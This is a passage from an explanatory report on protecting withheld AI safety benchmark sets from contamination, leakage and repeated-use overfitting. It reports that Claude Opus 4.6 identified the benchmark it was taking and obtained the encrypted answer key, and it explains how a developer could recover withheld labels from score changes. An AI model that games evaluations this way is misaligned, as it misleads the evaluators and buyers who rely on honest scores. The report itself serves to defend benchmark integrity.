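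The computing is often cheap. A full run of AgentFairBench's public split, with 1,080 model calls, costs about $2.20 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreeing on access is harder, because the cases could also leak from the evaluator.

A rerun also needs a tolerance, because hosted models can answer the same input differently. When Morla and colleagues repeated identical calls, Claude Haiku returned the same score only 34.8% of the time. The evaluator and publisher should agree before the rerun how far the four counts may differ, because otherwise the publisher can blame any gap on chance.

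### Sealed hardware

Sometimes a developer won't hand over its classifier and the publisher won't hand over the cases. Both can then send them in encrypted form to a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts from published software, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly what is running.
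2. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then send the encrypted model, test program and test cases.
3. The program runs the test inside the environment and releases only the overall result.
4. The hardware signs a second statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the program and the cases, and this goes into a public log.

For the invented benchmark, the result would be the four counts. The program could also recompute the root from the cases and salts to check that the reported run used the committed set. Rajore and colleagues propose a similar check.

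Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The sealed environment therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which is the figure for the ordinary processor. If the invented benchmark's cases average 500 tokens, the run would cost about $58, which is affordable, but take more than six days on one machine.

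Most of the slowdown comes from doing without a graphics chip. Rajore and colleagues used Nvidia H100 chips that have a sealed mode of their own, and compared three ways of running Llama-2-7B on a public dataset of 5,153 texts:

| Method | Time per text | Time for the set | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 s | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Sealed hardware | 0.0535 s | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
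| Multi-party computation | 12.27 s | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The times for the full set are scaled up from timings of ten texts per method. Sealing the chip added only about 1% to the running time. In multi-party computation, the two owners' machines exchange encrypted data, and neither learns the other's secrets. This needs no special hardware, but the efficient version assumes that both sides run the agreed program faithfully, so it protects the test cases and the model better than it protects readers from an owner who cheats.

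Sealed hardware moves trust to the manufacturer, which was Amazon in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on machines from two manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in either machine could then leak the test cases.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't depend on a hardware maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test results. The system turns a model into a fixed set of mathematical constraints, produces a proof for each answer, and ties all the proofs to a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A further proof can combine the answers into an accuracy score or a confusion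 matrix while keeping the individual answers private.

This is close to what a truncated benchmark needs, but their demonstrations kept the model secret and used public test data. A proof for a truncated benchmark would also have to hide the cases and show that they match the published root. The models were also small, and included handwritten-digit classifiers and a language model.

For large models, the main obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof, though it is falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and judges such proofs impractical for production. *Sable* (2026) reports proving 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, an earlier system that was already much faster than the one *DiFR* cites, although part of the gain comes from a better graphics chip. At the published rates, proving a million tokens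 for a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 11 days with zkLLM and four to seven hours with Sable.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the cases stay hidden. The paper cites another recent system, FlashProve, which does guarantee this with a similar amount of computation per active parameter. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves only a sample of a model's layers. It scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters, but that result comes from a single run.

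A publisher could now consider a proof for a small guardrail model, especially if neither side will accept the other's choice of evaluator or hardware. In most other cases, sealed graphics chips offer similar assurance with much less computing. With either method, the publisher still needs people to audit the labels, because labeling errors make F1 wrong even when the computation is correct.

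## Protecting the withheld set from contamination and repeated use

An audit can confirm that the publisher of the invented benchmark ran the right program on the right cases. The score may still be a poor measure of ability if the classifier, or the people who built it, had already got hold of some cases or labels. This can happen in four main ways:

| Route | What gets out | Cases at risk |
|---|---|---|
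| Training on published cases | Text and labels | Public sample |
| Logging by the provider of a hosted model | Text, usually without labels | Every case in the run |
| Lookup during the test | Text, often with answers | Any case whose text is on the web |
| Tuning on score feedback | Information about labels | Every scored case |

Logging is the hardest to avoid, because the provider of a hosted model receives every prompt and, as Truong and colleagues warn, may store it and later train on it. Running a hosted guardrail on the withheld set just once gives its provider all 1,900 prompts. The provider doesn't receive the labels, but it could guess most of them by reading the prompts. Hosted judge models, translation services and annotation tools also receive the text, sometimes with the labels.

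### A classifier that has memorised the public sample

Suppose that a developer trains a new version of the classifier on web data that includes the benchmark's repository. The new version has memorised the 100 public cases (the 50/50 sample) and is otherwise unchanged:

| Set | F1 before | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample | 0.842 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.000 |
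| Withheld set | 0.713 | 280 | 70 | 155 | 1,395 | 0.713 |
| Full set | 0.727 | 330 | 70 | 155 | 1,445 | 0.746 |

The full-set F1 rises by 0.019 although the classifier is no better at judging unfamiliar cases. The gain is small because only 5% of the benchmark is public. If the publisher had released a random half, memorising it would have raised the full-set F1 from 0.727 to 0.857.

Once models have had a chance to train on the public sample, the publisher should report a withheld-only figure for each new one. A later model's withheld F1 should be compared with the first classifier's withheld F1 of 0.713, not its full-set F1 of 0.727, because the withheld set has a smaller share of positive cases. Alternatively, the publisher can weight the withheld cases to match the full set, which avoids using public cases that a model may have memorised. Each withheld positive case then counts as 400/350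 and each negative case as 1,600/1,550. For the first classifier, this turns 280 true positives into 320 and 155 false positives into 160, which again gives an F1 of 0.727.

A model may have seen the public sample even if the sample was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that the cutoff usually describes the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that developers may add newer material afterwards. It is therefore safer to treat any model released after the public sample as possibly contaminated.

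Deliberately training a model on a public test set can greatly inflate its score. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small, old models, such as variants of GPT-2 and T5, that scored highly on parts of a well-known leaderboard after training on its public test sets, but did not generalise to the parts left out of their training.

### Canary strings

A canary string, a marker that lets a publisher trace copies of a file, should be long, random and found nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can give a trained model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. If the model completes it correctly, it almost certainly trained on a document containing the canary.

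That document might have been a web page about the canary, so completing the string doesn't prove that the model saw the cases, let alone that its score is inflated. Failing to complete it proves even less, since somebody may have copied the cases without the string. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability*, a paper on detecting contamination, that the publisher has to plan a canary before release, so it can't help a benchmark that is already in circulation.

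The withheld files should have canaries too, with a different string in each copy sent to an auditor or evaluator. If one of the strings later turns up in a model or on a website, the publisher knows whose copy leaked. The string should be in the file but not in the prompts sent to the classifier, because a model could learn to use it to recognise the test.

### Searching the training data

A developer can also search its training data for the test cases. Outsiders rarely can, because most companies don't publish the data. Oblakov and colleagues searched their own guardrail's training data and published the results, which few developers do.

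They found that 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0 overlapped with their training data, although they had tried to remove such overlaps before training. The overlap was 27.1% for a set of Russian prompt-injection attacks (instructions planted to override a model's own), which came from a repository they had also used for training.

The overlap had little measurable effect on the Aegis score. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and the strictest filter lowered it to 0.809. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found that removing contaminated exam questions made little difference and was about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. A model can store a text without using it to answer, so the share of contaminated cases doesn't measure how much a score is inflated.

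Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that a stable score doesn't prove good generalisation either. Their guardrail missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian attacks, so no choice of rows to remove could change its recall much. Their search also compares words only within one language, so it found just 0.07% overlap for an English translation of the same attacks, even though the guardrail had trained on some of the Russian originals.

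Outsiders who lack the training data can test whether a text is suspiciously predictable to a model, a method called membership inference. Braun reports that it does little better than chance when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. Some published successes compared older texts with newer ones, which a program could tell apart by topic and style without using the model. Braun's method looks for traces in a model's internal activations, and it detected none even in models that researchers had deliberately trained on test items. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction.

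A simpler test for contamination uses the order of the cases. If the publisher shuffles the public file before releasing it, a model that was not trained on the file should assign that order about the same probability as any other. A clearly higher probability for the published order is good evidence that the model was trained on the file. The test requires access to the model's probabilities and misses cases that leaked one at a time or in paraphrase.

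### Comparing public and withheld scores

A tester who compares scores to detect contamination needs cases that the model can't have seen but that otherwise resemble the suspect ones. According to Braun, only a random split of a single pool guarantees this, and most benchmarks lack one. A truncated benchmark has one if its publisher drew the public sample at random.

With the 50/50 sample, the comparison should use recall and the false-positive rate, because F1 differs between the two sets even without contamination. The classifier that memorised everything would have a recall of 1.0 on the public sample and 0.8 on the withheld set. With a sample of 100, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance. But a classifier that had memorised only a third of the public cases would have an expected gap of 0.067, which could easily be chance.

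If a classifier from before the release shows the same gap between public and withheld scores, the cause is probably how the items were drawn, not contamination. Without that baseline, even the direction of a gap can be ambiguous, so Epstein was right not to treat the AusClinBench difference as a test for contamination. Equal scores can also mislead, because a model trained on both sets will show no gap.

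### Newly written twins

Researchers can write new cases to match a benchmark that is already fully public. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Scale AI built in 2024 to match GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Braun says the writers matched the problems on how many people could solve them, how many steps they took and how large the answers were. Scores fell by at most about 8 percentage points from the old set to the new one, and frontier models showed little or no drop.

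*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, interprets this result cautiously. Models that assigned higher probability to the old problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests exposure, and the scores of some Phi and Mistral models dropped the most. But the study can't rule out other explanations, such as a small difference in difficulty that affects weaker models more. It also doesn't guarantee that no model had seen the new problems.

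In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built a matching dataset, or "retrospective holdout", for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They evaluated 20 language models and found that some had scores inflated by as much as 16 percentage points. Contamination can therefore affect safety benchmarks as well as tests of ability.

When a twin is made of more recent material, a lower score on it may not be due to contamination alone. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) refresh the medical benchmark *LiveClin* twice a year from newly published case reports. GPT-5 scored 45.0% on older cases and almost 10 points less on cases from after its cutoff. They attribute the difference to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the comparison can't separate the two. The same would happen with jailbreaks, because this year's attacks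 may use techniques that weren't in the training data for last year's classifier. A publisher who writes all the cases at once and holds some back avoids this problem.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and has to fix it, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, and developers soon reported scores on it for almost every major model. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores because of faulty tests and contamination.

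OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for extra features, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults. At least 16.4% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

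To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. These examples are strong evidence that the models had trained on those tasks, but OpenAI doesn't give the share of the 500 tasks that each model had memorised, or how many points memorisation added to its score.

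A faulty test lowers the score of a model that solves the task properly, while contamination raises scores, probably most on faulty tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the unstated detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 solutions depended on memory.

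OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination in it. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time only because of faulty tasks. A review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

Withholding the tasks could have prevented the contamination, but it wouldn't have fixed the tests, just as withholding a classifier benchmark doesn't correct its wrong labels.

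### Answers looked up during the test

An agent with web access can find a test case without having trained on it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that web search results contained the correct answer for 25.3% of 513 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined how often agents come across benchmark answers while searching the web. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and checked the pages it opened. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA.

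The effect on scores was much smaller than those rates suggest. Gemini scored 99% on the 100 questions with web search and 97% without it, so it could have answered most of them anyway. Wang and colleagues estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 difficult medical and biological questions. That figure seems to be the gap between Tongyi's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions where its searches returned no benchmark pages (20.8%). Those two accuracies cover different sets of questions. Tongyi found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, and counting all three as wrong would lower its score by 2 points.

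Corrections by developers have also been small. Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after a better check flagged 11 problems that the multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 5 of 11 flagged problems, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Rerunning is fairer than marking every flagged answer wrong, because some would have been right anyway.

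Encrypting published answers keeps most automated crawlers from reading them, but it may not stop a capable agent. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the encrypted answer key. The better defence is to keep the answers unpublished and control what the agent can reach. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a test environment with no network access and a project history that stops before the real fix. If the task includes web research, the publisher can provide a fixed collection of pages and log which ones the agent opens.

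Most guardrails have no web access, so looking up test cases online is a concern mainly for monitors that can use tools. Keeping a case private does not prevent this if its text came from a public forum or dataset, where the monitor could still find it.

### What a change in F1 reveals

A developer can learn the labels of withheld cases from nothing but scores. Suppose that it submits the classifier twice, and that the second version flags one more case than the first:

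| Submission | TP | FN | FP | F1 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 80 | 160 | 0.7273 | 0.73 |
| Second, if the extra case is positive | 321 | 79 | 160 | 0.7287 | 0.73 |
| Second, if the extra case is negative | 320 | 80 | 161 | 0.7264 | 0.73 |

If F1 is reported to four decimals, a developer can change its verdict on one item and infer that item's label from the change in F1. This requires control over individual verdicts, which the developer has if it runs the classifier on its own servers or submits a file of verdicts. By repeating this, it could eventually recover every label.

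Rounding to two decimals hides this step but not every such step. The developer knows the labels of the public cases, so it can deliberately flag two more harmless ones to lower the exact score to 0.7256. If it then flags a case whose label it doesn't know, the rounded score stays at 0.73 if the case is positive and drops to 0.72 if it is negative. A good report should also publish the four counts, which make the label even easier to infer. The danger comes from many nearly identical submissions, so a publisher can safely release exact counts once for each finished classifier but shouldn't return them after every experiment.

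Even a developer who never targets single cases can fit a classifier to the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme version for accuracy:

1. Submit verdicts chosen by coin flips, many times over.
2. Keep the submissions that scored above 50%, and reverse the verdicts in the others.
3. For each case, take the majority verdict.

On 1,900 cases, 100 random submissions would raise the apparent accuracy from 50% to about 57%, and 400 would raise it to about 64%. Accuracy on new cases would still be 50%. A developer who keeps every change that happens to raise the score does a milder version of the same thing, perhaps without realising it.

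### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way of answering many questions about a private set without wearing it out. For a truncated benchmark, the public sample would serve as the visible set:

1. The publisher chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget.
2. The developer asks for an average, such as the share of cases that a classifier gets right.
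3. The publisher calculates it on both the public sample and the withheld set.
4. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some noise added to the comparison, the publisher returns the public figure. The developer has learned almost nothing about the withheld set.
5. If they differ by more, the publisher returns the withheld figure with noise added and takes one from the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the publisher stops answering.

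The reusable holdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value for new cases of the same kind, even if the developer based each question on earlier answers. The withheld set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget. In a simulation with random labels, a classifier tuned on an ordinary holdout appeared to be more than 60% accurate, while the reusable holdout correctly put accuracy at about 50%.

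The method is awkward for the invented benchmark, partly because F1 isn't an average over cases. The developer would have to ask for the rates of true positives, false positives and false negatives and combine them. The public sample is also too small, since accuracy on 100 random cases has a standard error of about 0.03. A tight threshold would use up the budget on chance differences, and a loose one would miss real overfitting. The method becomes practical with a public sample of a thousand or more cases.

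### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is simpler and needs no public sample:

1. The publisher chooses a step size, such as 0.01.
2. The first submission gets its score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. A later submission gets a new score, again rounded, only if it beats the best displayed score by more than one step.
4. Otherwise the publisher shows the old best score again.

This defeats the rounding trick, because a submission that scores slightly worse gets the same reply whether its extra case was positive or negative. Random submissions are also nearly useless, since few of them beat the best score by a full step.

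The guarantee concerns the best score on display. With n cases and k submissions, and a suitable step size, it differs from the true accuracy of the best submission so far by at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The bound on the error barely grows with the number of submissions. For 1,900 cases, the expression is 0.19 after 100 submissions and 0.21 after 10,000. The Ladder is still a sensible precaution on a benchmark of this size, but its formal guarantee has little practical value because an error of 0.19 would be far too large to be useful. The guarantee, like the reusable holdout's, covers averages such as accuracy, so a publisher who applies the Ladder to F1 can't rely on the proof.

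### How much overfitting repeated use has caused

In practice, repeated use has done less damage than these attacks suggest. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, shows participants their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, then ranks them on a hidden part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although participants had submitted repeatedly.

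In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. If the better models had owed their lead to tuning on the old test set, that lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

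These results are probably mild partly because successive models make similar mistakes, which also limits the gain from choosing among private variants. Most participants were also trying to build a good model, not to extract labels. Neither reason offers much reassurance to the publisher of a safety benchmark that buyers or regulators rely on, because companies have more to gain from a high score on it. The invented benchmark also has only 350 withheld positive cases, so chance affects its scores more.

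Oblakov and colleagues didn't record how often they consulted their three development sets when deciding which changes to keep. Their guardrail then flagged 56.3% of the harmless replies in the set reserved for the final test, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in two of the development sets. They don't attribute the higher rate to repeated use, because the reserved replies were unusual, consisting of role-play in response to jailbreaks. A reserved set measures overfitting only if it comes from the same random draw as the development sets, though one drawn differently can still reveal a weakness that they missed.

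### Keeping the withheld set usable

Simple limits on access are probably more useful to most publishers than either algorithm. A publisher could allow each developer two scored runs per release of the benchmark, counting failed and unpublished runs. It could also return exact counts only for a version that the developer is about to release. If a developer tests two independent variants and chooses the better one, F1 rises by about 0.01 on average, well within the margin of error. The limit should apply to the whole company so that a developer can't get more runs by opening several accounts.

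Before sending withheld prompts to a hosted model, the publisher should agree terms with the provider that rule out training on the prompts, set a date for deleting them and specify who may read them in the meantime. Safety benchmarks need particular care because harmful prompts are the most likely to set off a provider's abuse checks, and the provider may keep flagged text longer or have staff review it. The publisher usually can't verify that the provider has followed the terms, so it should also record which provider received which cases and when. If the publisher learns of a leak, it can then recalculate scores on the cases that the provider never received.

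Labels should be stored on a different machine from the prompts and matched to them only by case number. The first machine sends prompts to the classifier and collects the verdicts, and a second machine without network access compares the verdicts with the labels. Someone who breaks into the first machine, or an agent that explores it during a test, will not find the labels there.

It also helps if the publisher holds some cases in reserve, as NitiBench+ does, and runs no classifier on them until it suspects a leak. If the invented benchmark had 500 extra cases from the same random draw, the publisher could run a suspect classifier on them and compare its score with its score on the 1,900. With 100 positive cases among the 500, the margin on recall would be about ±0.08, so the check would detect only a serious leak. Each check also exposes the reserve, so the publisher should use it sparingly.

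The publisher will eventually have to replace cases. The new cases should follow the same written specification as the old ones, with the same shares of each label and category, and the publisher should choose them before running any classifier on them. Even then, they may differ in difficulty. Suppose the publisher replaces 100 positive and 400 negative cases. A classifier that flagged 80 of the old positives and 40 of the old negatives now flags 70 of the new positives and 48 of the new negatives. Its F1 falls from 0.727 to 0.642, although the classifier hasn't changed. A second classifier that scores 0.72 on the new cases would look worse than the first if compared with its old score of 0.727, even though the second does better on the same cases.

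To keep scores comparable, the publisher should run several unchanged classifiers on both the old and new versions and publish the results side by side. The publisher should be able to store and run these classifiers itself, because a provider may alter or retire a hosted model. Ideally, the classifiers also date from before the first release, because one that has memorised some of the old cases would do worse on the new ones and make the new version look harder than it is.

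The version log should also include each change's likely effect on scores. In its log for SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI marks most changes as not expected to affect existing scores. Scores rose significantly after a major upgrade of its test software in February 2026, so Epoch reran the key models and now excludes pre-upgrade results from its main chart.
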